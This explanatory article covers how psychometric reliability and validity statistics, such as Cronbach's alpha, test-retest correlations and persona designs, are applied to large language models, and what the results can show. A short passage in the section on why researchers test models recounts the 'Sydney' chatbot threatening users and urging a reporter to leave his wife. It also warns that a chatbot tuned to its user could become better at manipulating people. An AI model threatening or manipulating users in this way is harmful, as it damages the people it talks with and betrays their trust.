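# Psychometric reliability and validity tests applied to language-model agents: Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda 6 and the multitrait-multimethod approach

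## What a psychological test measures, and why people give one to a language model

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures attributes nobody can observe directly, such as personality, intelligence and values. Psychometricians write tests for these attributes and use statistics to check whether the tests work. Since 2022 a growing number of researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and run the same statistics on the answers. Cronbach's alpha and Guttman's lambda 6 both gauge how closely the answers to a test's questions correlate with one another. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table for checking whether different tests of one attribute agree.

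Psychologists devised these tools for people, and it is still unclear what a good result means when a language model fills in the questionnaire. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, describes a continuing dispute over whether such tests detect meaningful underlying patterns in a model or only a skilful statistical imitation of people.

### From items to a score

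A personality questionnaire consists of items, usually short statements that the respondent rates from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). A scale is a set of items whose ratings the tester adds up or averages into one score for one trait. The four items below come from an extraversion scale in the International Personality Item Pool's *The Items in the 7 Preliminary IPIP Scales Measuring the 7 Factors*, but the ratings are invented.

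| Item | Keying | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make friends easily | + | 4 | 4 |
| Take charge | + | 3 | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Keep in the background | − | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The last two items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them indicates low extraversion. The tester subtracts each of those ratings from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. (With six response options, the tester subtracts from 7.) The extraversion score is the average of the four items, (4 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 4.0. Without the reversal it would have been 2.5, making an outgoing person look rather shy.

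Reverse-keyed items also offer some protection against respondents who agree with everything. Someone who answers 5 to four items, two of them reverse-keyed, gets 5, 5, 1 and 1 after flipping, which averages to 3, the middle of the scale. The extraversion section of the International Personality Item Pool's *New IPIP 50 item scale* has five items keyed in each direction.

Psychologists treat extraversion as a latent trait, a lasting disposition that they infer from its presumed effects. The four ratings are among those effects, so the 4.0 is evidence of extraversion rather than extraversion itself. A construct is the broader term for any theoretical attribute a test is supposed to measure, such as a personality trait or an ability. It is much less clear that a language model has a lasting disposition that causes its ratings. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by using "construct" only for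 systematic patterns in a model's output, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them.

Nearly all the statistics in this field are calculated from variance and correlation. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. If four people rate an item 2, 2, 4 and 4, the mean is 3, each rating is 1 away from it, and the variance is 1. Statistical software usually divides the sum of the squares by one less than the number of respondents, which makes little difference in large samples. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

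Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the same four people rate a second item 1, 3, 3 and 5, we find the correlation by first multiplying each person's distance from the first item's average by their distance from the second's. The products are 2, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1. Dividing that average by both standard deviations (1 and about 1.41) gives a correlation of about 0.71, so people who agree with the first item tend to agree with the second.

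Both calculations need respondents who differ. If all four people had given the same rating, the variance would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. This is a nuisance with language models, because one model that answers a questionnaire once is a sample of one.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that is not random error. Testers can estimate it by repeating the test and comparing the results, or by measuring internal consistency, the degree to which the items of one scale vary together across respondents. Validity is a separate property that concerns whether the score measures what the tester says it measures and supports the conclusions people draw from it.

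A test can easily be reliable without being valid. If you measured the heads of a hundred adults, you would get almost the same numbers a week later, but head size would be a very poor measure of intelligence. Questionnaires can fail in the same way. Any one person would give nearly the same rating to ten rewordings of "I enjoy parties", so a questionnaire made of them would have excellent internal consistency. It would be just as consistent if it were titled "Honesty Test", but an employer could not use the scores to tell who will steal.

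Psychometricians treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because a score that is mostly noise cannot track anything. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applies both requirements to language models. The test is unreliable if a model rates itself as agreeable on some items and contradicts itself on others. Even when its answers are perfectly consistent, they may reveal little about how agreeably the model behaves in other tasks. Gregory Serapio-García told St John's College, Cambridge, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in a real task under the same prompts (*‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*).

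Language models may also change their answers when a question is reworded, which testers seldom worry about with people. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, distinguish consistency across items from consistency within one item. The usual coefficients measure whether answers to different questions fit together. To check consistency within an item, Shu and colleagues put the same question in slightly different ways (true/false instead of yes/no, for instance) and counted how often the answer stayed the same. A model could score well on the usual coefficients and still fail this check, or the reverse.

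Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. A new questionnaire for depression makes a convenient example, most of it borrowed from Serapio-García and colleagues:

- Content validity: the items cover the whole construct. A depression test with questions only about sleep would lack it.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from another measure of the same construct, here an established one such as the Beck Depression Inventory.
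- Discriminant validity: the scores agree much less with measures of something else, such as proficiency in English.
- Criterion validity: the scores relate to outside facts that theory connects with the construct, such as how much negative emotion a person feels.

"Construct validity" is the overall judgement that a score reflects its construct. Content validity is a problem with language models because the published questionnaires may well have been in the training text, and Ye and colleagues warn that such exposure can bias the measurement of traits. Researchers can avoid this by writing new items, but they then have to show that the new items cover the construct, which Ye and colleagues find they rarely do.

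### The Big Five and its two usual questionnaires

Most of the work on language models uses the Big Five, which describes human personality in terms of five broad traits. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists the adjectives that psychologists associate with each trait. People high in openness are curious and imaginative, and those high in conscientiousness are organized and responsible. Extraverted people are talkative and energetic, and agreeable people are kind and forgiving. People high in neuroticism tend to be anxious, tense and touchy.

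The IPIP-NEO, the longer of the two usual questionnaires, has 300 items, 60 for each trait. It is a free counterpart to the commercial Revised NEO Personality Inventory, and its items come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection that went online in 1998 and now holds over 3,000 items. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items. It grew out of the idea that a language has adjectives for the personality differences that matter to its speakers, so its items are built closely around such adjectives ("I see myself as someone who is talkative"). Because the two tests differ in length and origin, researchers can use one to check the other.

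Some studies instead use the HEXACO model, which adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. Some work on language models also uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, though Serapio-García and colleagues consider it psychometrically unsound and personality researchers generally avoid it.

### How a language model takes a test

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. If a user gives it a question, it may continue with another question rather than an answer. Developers train a base model further to do what users ask, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Public chatbots are instruction-tuned, and most of the research concerns such models.

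To administer an item, the researcher puts it into a prompt, the text that the model continues. The prompts that Serapio-García and colleagues used contained an introductory phrase ("Thinking about the statement,"), then the item, then a request for a rating, with an explanation of what each number means.

Researchers commonly get a model's answer in one of two ways. They let the model write freely and look for a number in the text, or they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. If "4" has a probability of 0.50 as the next word and "1", "2", "3" and "5" each have less, the recorded answer is 4. Some companies do not give access to these probabilities, so for many models Serapio-García and colleagues used software that blocks every output except the response options, which gives much the same result.

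Freely written answers are closer to how people use chatbots, as Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge, but they are messier, and some are not answers at all. Shu and colleagues tested how often 17 models produced a valid option, and found that a single space after the colon at the end of the prompt could change Falcon-7B from always producing one to never doing so. Restricting the output guarantees a valid answer, but it may hide that the model had no sensible one. Ye and colleagues also cite work in which the probabilities and the model's explicit choices disagreed.

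A person sees the whole questionnaire and remembers earlier answers, which is one reason people answer consistently. Many researchers instead give the model each item in a fresh prompt. This prevents each answer from influencing the next, but it also removes that source of consistency.

Often the prompt also contains a persona, a short description of somebody the model is to answer as. One that Serapio-García and colleagues used mentions a love of mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter. The literature frequently calls a model with a persona an "agent", though it may well be just a chatbot with a short biography in its prompt. Elsewhere in AI, "agent" usually means a system that acts, for example by browsing the web or running code. Some psychometric studies come closer to that meaning by putting models into simulated situations where they have to make decisions.

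### Why researchers do it

One reason to give a language model a personality test is safety. In 2023 journalists published conversations with "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users and urged one reporter to leave his wife. Serapio-García and colleagues hope a validated test could detect such tendencies before a company releases a model, so that developers could steer it away from, for example, very low agreeableness. They also see commercial uses in matching a chatbot's manner to its task or user, but warn that this could make it better at manipulating people.

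Other researchers use a test to check whether a model has adopted an assigned persona. *Is persona enough for personality?* (2024) reports on 1,000 personas that specified high or low levels of personality traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, took a HEXACO test in each role. Its scores matched the description on 3,594 of 5,000 specified levels, or about 72%. Random guessing between "high" and "low" would match about half, though the authors call the result high consistency. When a description left out a trait, the model tended to score high on it.

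The most ambitious use is to replace human participants, which researchers call silicon sampling. Surveying a thousand people is slow and expensive, while simulating a thousand personas costs very little. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) had a more modest use in mind, with models as imperfect stand-ins early in a project, when researchers are still looking for candidate explanations. Ye and colleagues cite both favourable results and evidence that simulated samples misrepresent social groups or understate the variety within them.

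### From GPT-3 to the first formal validation

People have tried to give computers psychological tests since at least 1964, when Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests. Personality tests became possible only once programs could respond to statements about themselves. In 2022 Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a values scale, with each item in its own prompt. They collected 100 answers per item at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and one set of answers with no randomness.

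GPT-3's average scores were broadly similar to those of human samples. The correlations between its traits all lay between −0.13 and 0.15, and resembled the human pattern for only some pairs of traits. The design could hardly have produced stronger correlations. Apart from the temperature setting, the sets of answers differed only by chance, so nothing linked a high score on one trait to a high or low score on another.

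In a paper that first appeared in June 2022, Jiang and colleagues built a multiple-choice test from IPIP items and used "internal consistency" in an unusual sense, to mean that one model's answers to the items for a trait lie close together. They took a spread similar to a human's as a sign of a stable personality, and concluded that GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Alpaca, had reached that level. Their figures support this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5, whose answers were more spread out than the average person's on all five traits. On openness, the standard deviation of its answers was 1.76, against 1.06 for the average person.

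Serapio-García and colleagues posted their preprint in 2023 and describe it as the first to apply the standard checks from reliability through construct validity. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. For that version, they tested 18 models, each under 1,250 combinations of persona and wording, and found reliable and valid scores for some, mainly the larger instruction-tuned ones.

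Researchers have continued to run such checks. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports satisfactory discriminant and predictive validity for all the GPT and LLaMA models it covers, and satisfactory convergent validity for all except LLaMA-2. Even in that study, the newest models date from 2024.

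## Who counts as the respondent when a language model takes a test

A questionnaire does not have one fixed reliability. Because reliability is a share of variance, it depends on how much the respondents really differ:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose random error adds a variance of 0.1 to extraversion scores on a questionnaire. In a mixed crowd whose real extraversion has a variance of 0.9, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. Tour guides are nearly all outgoing, so their real variance might be only 0.1, and the same questionnaire with the same error would have a reliability of 0.50.

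Researchers who give a test to a language model have to decide what counts as a respondent, a question that doesn't arise with people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary somewhat, or a population from which each prompt draws an individual. They note that some earlier studies assumed the first and others the second. In practice, researchers must choose what to use as the rows of the data table, where each row is a respondent and each column an item. They have four main options.

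| Each row is | Rows differ because of | What the statistics could support |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the same prompt on one model | Chance in the choice of words | A claim about how steady the model's answers are |
| One version of the prompt | Phrasing, format or question order | A claim about how far the model's answers depend on such details |
| One persona given to the same model | The description in the prompt | A claim about how coherently the model plays different characters |
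| One of several models | How developers built and trained them | A claim about how models differ from one another |

Only a panel of different models closely resembles the samples of people psychologists use to validate a test. Rewordings of a prompt are an awkward basis for a coefficient of internal consistency because ideally the answers would not vary across them at all. A high coefficient would mean that changes in phrasing raise or lower the scores on all the items of a scale together, which is undesirable. With personas, a high coefficient indicates that the model plays characters consistently, so that a character who likes parties also talks to strangers. It doesn't show how extraverted the model is without an assigned character, or whether that question has an answer.

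### One model, almost no variance

The simplest plan is to give one model the same questionnaire many times. Sühr and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 with the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory. Without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, which uses the correlations between items to find groups that rise and fall together. An item that always gets the same answer cannot be correlated with any other. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem.

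To get around this, the researchers fixed the answer to the first question at one of the five options and had the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. This produced enough variation to analyse, but the variation they deliberately introduced came from only five starting points, although they collected 100 questionnaires.

A model that gives exactly the same answers on every run is perfectly repeatable, but its reliability coefficient is undefined because its scores don't vary. If one answer differs in a hundred runs, the scores have some variance, but all of it is error, so the reliability is zero. A missing or very low coefficient in this design is therefore not evidence that the model answers erratically.

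Giving a model different personas usually makes its answers vary, though not on every item. Serapio-García and colleagues found two IPIP-NEO items on which one Google model, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, never changed its answer across 1,250 combinations of persona and wording. They had to remove both items to compute the reliability of the conscientiousness and openness scales.

### 1,250 profiles from 50 biographies

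The persona design of Serapio-García and colleagues is the best-known answer to missing variance. They assembled each prompt from five parts:

1. a fixed instruction to respond in a way that matches a description;
2. one of 50 short biographies, sampled from an existing dataset of dialogues (one is of a mother who lives by a lake and owns an upholstery shop);
3. one of five lead-ins, such as "Considering the statement," or "Regarding the statement,";
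4. the item itself;
5. one of five answer formats, which offer the same options in slightly different words ("rate how accurate this is about you", "rate how accurate or inaccurate this is about you").

The researchers combined 50 biographies, five lead-ins and five formats into 1,250 combinations, which they call simulated response profiles. Under every profile, each of the 18 models answered 419 items, made up of the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 75 more items about emotions, aggression, values and creativity. Each model gave 523,750 answers, for a total of over nine million.

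The researchers used the same profiles for every test, so they could pair the upholsterer's IPIP-NEO score under a given wording with her BFI score under the matching wording, as one would pair two tests taken by the same person. This pairing is the main advantage over simple repetition, where nothing links run 17 of one test with run 17 of another.

The 1,250 profiles come from only 50 biographies, each used 25 times with changes of wording that ought to make no difference, so they are not equivalent to 1,250 respondents. The less those changes affect the model's answers, the closer the 25 rows come to being copies. If a psychologist studied 50 people and entered each person's questionnaire 25 times, the correlations would stay the same but appear more precise, and the study would reveal nothing more about people.

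Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much information remains when rows come in clusters:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, m is the number per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same cluster. With 1,250 rows, 25 per biography and an invented ρ of 0.8, the effective sample is 1,250 / (1 + 24 × 0.8), or about 62. If the rows were exact copies (ρ = 1), it would be 50. The formula is only a rough guide because every biography uses the same 25 wordings.

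Even 50 is a slight overcount, because two of the biographies describe the same widow who wants to be a famous photographer, with the sentences reordered and one added. An East Asian pizza lover named Tom also appears twice.

Serapio-García and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that conventional factor analysis was inappropriate because the personas were "deterministically duplicated" and combined with changes of instruction, so the variation was not random enough to stand for differences between individuals. Yet they report correlations as significant at p < 0.0001 from 1,250 observations per model. Their high Cronbach's alpha values are best read as descriptions of how some models portrayed about 50 characters.

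Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the general mistake of treating dependent observations as independent. Lin advises researchers to decide on the unit of analysis before collecting data. They can then average the answers within each cluster or use a statistical model that allows for the clustering, and they should report the number of clusters.

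### Other personas, other correlations

If the personas are the respondents, choosing the personas means choosing the population. *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (De Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024) shows how much this can matter. De Winter and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,000 short personas, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and a few characteristics. A later version of GPT-4 rated every persona on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, a sensation-seeking scale, and scales for three dark traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They repeated each questionnaire ten times with the items in random order and averaged the answers. The prompt asked the model to imagine the person and "rate this person", so GPT-4 was arguably more a judge of fictional characters than a respondent.

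Some correlations between traits matched the human literature, such as the negative ones between agreeableness and all three dark traits. But extraversion correlated at 0.50 with psychopathy, compared with roughly zero in people, and at −0.26 with conscientiousness, compared with 0.21 in a study of humans.

The researchers then generated four more sets of 2,000 personas. For two of them they asked for "realistic" people, and the correlations hardly changed. They changed more when the descriptions used Big Five vocabulary or when the personas were "cinematic", a set that included Indiana Jones and Ellen Ripley. Scores also varied more among the cinematic personas than in the original set, with the standard deviation rising from 3.35 to 9.98 for Machiavellianism and from 2.48 to 10.19 for psychopathy.

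A wider spread of scores also raises reliability. Tripling the standard deviation multiplies the variance by about nine. If the error stayed the same, a Machiavellianism scale with a reliability of 0.70 among the original personas would reach about 0.97 among the film characters, with the same model and items. A researcher could therefore raise the coefficient by including more villains among the personas. De Winter and colleagues conclude that there is no single "population value", since the type of persona determines the result.

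### A panel of models

When the respondents are different models, researchers do not have to create the differences between them, but there may be too few of them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) pools roughly 2,400 to 5,000 observations for each comparison, but they come from 11 models, which the paper lists as a limit on its statistical precision. More prompts per model cannot make up for having few models. Some panels are larger, such as the 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), but models from one company are probably not fully independent, because they may share training data and methods.

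Unlike personas, panels can still show whether models differ from one another by more than noise. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair (2026) analysed 74.9 million ratings that 10 open-weight models (models anyone can download) gave to over 100,000 words on 14 properties. Because each model rated the words repeatedly, Kriegmair could split the variance into four parts: what the models agree on about a word, a model's general lean toward high or low ratings, its particular reactions to particular words, and what is left over. The particular reactions formed a recognisable pattern for each model, and its reactions on 13 of the properties helped to predict those on the fourteenth.

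That is fairly good evidence that these 10 models have individual quirks, though the quirks concern words and may not be personality traits. It is weaker evidence about models in general, even with millions of ratings.

### Do the answers repeat?

Whatever a researcher counts as the respondent, it matters whether the same respondent would give the same answers again. Lin distinguishes three kinds of reliability evidence that are easily confused. Test-retest reliability is agreement between independent runs of the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Internal consistency is agreement between different items on one scale.

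A model's answers can be stable across runs without being consistent between items, and the reverse can also happen. A model that answers 5 to every item on every run, however the researcher phrases it, is perfectly stable, but it agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Another model might describe itself as a thorough extravert in one run and a thorough introvert in the next. Its answers within each run are consistent, but its average score across the two runs describes neither.

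In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested how consistently GPT-5-mini answers when the same survey is repeated. They gave it 1,000 personas, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked each persona 15 attitude questions in three separate runs. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in the answers that comes from differences between personas rather than between runs of the same persona. It averaged 0.825, where 1 would mean identical answers every time, and ranged from 0.645 for interest in politics to 0.947 for personal responsibility to reduce climate change. Two runs gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time.

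People do not repeat their answers perfectly either. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), two answers from the same person to the same item correlated at 0.612, across 2,058 people and 49 items. The questions and statistics differ, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-5-mini playing a persona seems at least as repeatable as a typical survey participant. This kind of coefficient also rises when the personas differ more from each other, but the noise itself was small too, with variance between runs only about a tenth of the variance among the matched humans' answers.

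A single answer is less reliable when the model has no persona. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* compares 50 models' answers to duplicate items in a large collection of questionnaires. For three items that appeared twice with identical prompts, the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases (coincidentally the same figure as for GPT-5-mini) and correlated at 0.550. When each model's answers were averaged over 35 duplicated items, the two averages correlated at 0.915 across the models. Averages over many items therefore rank the models in much the same order each time, even though one answer from one model is weak evidence.

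Averaging over runs helps in the same way. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), the intraclass correlation for a single run of a personality test ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.96 for Gemini. When several runs were averaged, it was above 0.91 for every system. Adding a situation to the prompt lowered the single-run figures, for example from 0.87 to 0.79 for Claude. Lin points out that hardware rounding or an unannounced model update can still change answers when the temperature is set to zero, which researchers sometimes treat as a complete solution.

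*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that test-retest reliability is sensitive only to random error. A model that favors agreeable answers because they are common in its training text will favor them again on a retest, so the coefficient will be high despite this bias.

Rewording questions is a harder test of a model's consistency than repeating them. Shu and colleagues converted 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments to a yes/no format and asked them at temperature zero. One of the layout changes they tested, ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, left GPT-4's answer unchanged on 88% of questions, but Llama 2-7B-Chat's on only 33%.

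For 15 of the models, Shu and colleagues then made four changes to the content: using other answer labels (true/false for yes/no), reversing the order of the options, inserting a "not" into the statement, and rephrasing the statement to reverse its meaning without a negative word. The last two changes reverse the meaning, so a consistent model should switch its answer. Most models scored over 0.7 when only the order of the options changed, where random answering would score 0.5. When the meaning was reversed, 10 of the 15 scored close to or below 0.5. A model that answers yes to everything would score a perfect 1 when the order changes and 0 when the meaning is reversed, so the high scores on order mean little by themselves.

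Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 0.6 on all four tests, a lenient threshold that Shu and colleagues chose by inspecting the results. The tested models are old, and the open ones had at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the failure rate should not be generalized to current systems. Adding a personality to the prompt lowered average consistency on the reversals, and so did adding only the sentence "You are a normal person". The personas that supply the variance in persona designs may therefore also make individual answers less coherent.

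Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these stability tests, PERSIST, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. It covers more than 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the BFI and a questionnaire on the dark traits, one question at a time, with the earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. For most experiments they set the temperature to zero so that differences in the answers would come from these changes and not from random word choice.

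Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 for answers to the same question on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues regard this as serious instability and doubt that current models have the architecture for consistent behaviour. The variation seems rather modest for one questionnaire item, given how much people's own answers shift. It is more troubling because the models ran at temperature zero and only the order of the questions changed.

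Some of the expected remedies did not reduce variability. Rewriting the items to suit a language model ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") left it about the same. Having the model reason before answering mostly increased it, in tests that also included two Claude models. The researchers suggest that different runs produce different justifications, which lead to different answers. Keeping the conversation history reduced variability in the four models with 50 billion or more parameters but increased it in the 19 smaller ones. Paraphrasing increased variability in the four large models and had no clear effect in the smaller ones. Four models are too few to show whether these differences are a general effect of size.

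PERSIST measures how much an answer varies, but not whether answers to the items of a scale vary together. Tosato and colleagues did not calculate Cronbach's alpha, which they list among the checks their questionnaires still need before anyone can rely on them for language models.

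## Cronbach's alpha: what it computes and what it assumes

Cronbach's alpha summarises in one number how closely the items of a scale vary together across respondents. It usually falls between 0 and 1. Researchers can compute it from a single round of answers, which has helped make it one of the most widely reported questionnaire statistics.

Until the 1950s, testers usually estimated reliability by splitting a test into two halves, correlating the scores, and correcting the result because half a test is less reliable than a whole one. The answer depended on the split, and even ten items can be divided into two sets of five in 126 ways. *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (Cronbach, 1951) showed that a single formula gives the average of the coefficients from all the possible splits. The formula already existed, but Lee Cronbach gave it the name still used today. He chose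 "alpha" because he imagined a "Coefficient Beta" and several other companions, which he never wrote up (Cronbach, 1978).

### The formula

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and the total score is the sum of a respondent's item scores after the tester has reversed the scores on reverse-keyed items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, some respondents score high on nearly everything and others score low, so the totals spread out, the fraction shrinks and alpha rises.

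The sum of the item variances divided by the variance of the total never reaches zero, even when all k items are identical. The variance of the total is then k² times the variance of one item, so the fraction is 1/k. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by k / (k − 1) gives an alpha of exactly 1.

In the earlier example, four people rated one item 2, 2, 4 and 4 and another 1, 3, 3 and 5. The item variances are 1 and 2. The totals are 3, 5, 7 and 9, with a variance of 5, so alpha is 2/1 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.80. The variance of the total exceeds the sum of the item variances by 2, which is twice the covariance of the two items. Dividing that covariance by the product of the items' standard deviations gives their correlation.

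There is also a standardized form, which uses only k and the mean correlation between pairs of items, r:

standardized alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The two forms agree when all the items have the same variance. The two items above correlate at 0.71, which gives a standardized alpha of 0.83. This is slightly higher than the raw alpha of 0.80 because the second item's ratings are more spread out. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, considers the standardized form appropriate only if the tester puts all the items on a common scale before adding them up. The standardized form is still a convenient approximation for seeing how alpha behaves.

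Suppose four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5. The item variances sum to 4, and each of the six pairs adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the variance of the total score is 4 + 6 = 10. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. The standardized form gives the same result, 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80.

### When alpha equals reliability

In classical test theory, the framework behind alpha, every item score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average a respondent would get over many repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. Reliability is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from true scores.

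Alpha equals that share if two conditions hold. The true scores of any two respondents must differ by the same amount on every item. The errors must also be uncorrelated, meaning that an accidentally high rating on one item does not make accidentally high ratings on others more likely.

If only the second condition holds, alpha is lower than the reliability. For example, four items might each have a variance of 1 and uncorrelated errors. When extraversion rises by one standard deviation, the true score rises by 0.9 on two of the items and by 0.3 on the other two. The variance of the total score is 7.96, of which (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)² = 5.76 is true variance. The reliability is therefore 5.76 / 7.96 = 0.72, but alpha is 0.66.

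Alpha can fall much further below reliability. *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021), which defends alpha against some of its critics, gives the deliberately silly example of adding up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The total would be highly repeatable, so its reliability would be close to 1, but the three measures barely correlate, so alpha would be near 0. For scales that come close to measuring one thing, alpha falls short by no more than a few hundredths in simulations, according to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*.

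Cronbach instead thought of the items as a sample from a large pool of similar items, and of alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two tests drawn at random from that pool. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* quotes his later view that alpha's tendency to run slightly low is "of no consequence". This interpretation suits language models rather well. If GPT-4 answers an extraversion scale under many personas, a high alpha suggests that another set of similar items would rank the personas in much the same order.

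Cronbach described alpha as consistency over items "holding occasion fixed", so it doesn't reveal whether the ranking would be the same in another run.

### Errors that the items share

Correlated error is the more worrying failure because it makes a test look more reliable than it is. In the earlier example of four items that correlate at 0.5, suppose extraversion accounts for only 0.3 of each correlation and the other 0.2 comes from some accident that affected all four answers in that run. Alpha is still 0.80, since the formula uses the correlations regardless of their cause. But extraversion accounts for only 4.8 of the total's variance of 10 (0.3 from each of the four items, plus 2 × 0.3 from each of the six pairs), so the reliability is 0.48.

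Psychometricians disagree about how often this happens, partly because they disagree about what counts as error. Critics of alpha often give the example of people who shade all their answers to look good. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that this influence would recur if the same people retook the test under the same conditions, so classical test theory counts it as part of the true score. Alpha would then remain a lower bound on how repeatable the scores are.

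This defence of the mathematics is fair, but it does little to help someone who wants to know how much of a score reflects extraversion. It also does not cover chance effects that differ from run to run. Sijtsma and Pfadt themselves recommend another coefficient, McDonald's omega, to researchers who want to exclude unwanted influences.

Language models have at least two sources of shared error that testers seldom have to consider with people. One is the model's own earlier answers. If the whole questionnaire is in one conversation, the model calculates each answer from text that includes its previous ones. When the temperature is above zero, the model may happen to answer 4 instead of 3 on the first item, which can raise its later answers, and the next run may start differently. People remember earlier answers too, but seldom word for word.

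Sühr and colleagues ran the BFI-2 with 100 personas, once with the earlier questions and answers in view and once with a fresh prompt for each item. Averaged over the five traits, alpha was 0.94 with the earlier answers in view and 0.85 with fresh prompts for Llama 2. The differences were smaller for GPT-4 (0.92 and 0.90) and GPT-3.5 (0.72 and 0.70). Alpha was 0.87 in a human sample. Each trait has 12 items, so by the standardized formula Llama 2's mean correlation between items rose from about 0.32 to 0.57, a much bigger change than the rise in alpha. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because earlier answers could help a model keep to its character, but alpha cannot distinguish this from a model merely repeating its earlier answers.

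The other source is shared prompt wording. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving each item its own prompt, but they used the same lead-in and the same answer format for all the items in a profile. Suppose that "rate how accurate or inaccurate this is about you" draws lower ratings than "rate how accurate this is about you". It would then lower the ratings of every item in the profiles that use it, and items keyed in the same direction would vary together for a reason unrelated to the persona. (Reverse-keyed items offset some of this.)

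Researchers could deal with this fairly easily by picking the wording at random for each item, which would turn its effects into ordinary noise. They could also average each persona's answers over all the wordings before computing alpha.

### Long scales and mixed scales

Even without correlated errors, alpha can be high when the items are only weakly related. Suppose a scale has 60 items, as each trait scale in the IPIP-NEO does, and the mean correlation between items is 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, one item explains 1% of the variance in another. Yet alpha is 60 × 0.1 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 0.87.

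This figure is a sound estimate of reliability, because adding up 60 weak indicators cancels much of their noise. But an alpha of 0.87 does not show that the items agree closely with each other. Cortina makes the same point with shorter scales, where an alpha of 0.80 requires a mean correlation of 0.57 for three items but only 0.28 for ten.

A scale that mixes unrelated traits can also have a high alpha. For example, 30 of the 60 items could be about talkativeness and 30 about tidiness, with correlations of 0.3 between items in the same block and zero between items in different blocks. Each block has 435 pairs, so the variance of the total is 60 + 2 × 870 × 0.3 = 582, and alpha is 60/59 × (1 − 60/582) = 0.91.

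That alpha is higher than the one for the 60 items with a uniform correlation of 0.1, although the total score is now almost uninterpretable. An average score could belong to someone talkative and untidy, someone quiet and tidy, or someone average on both traits.

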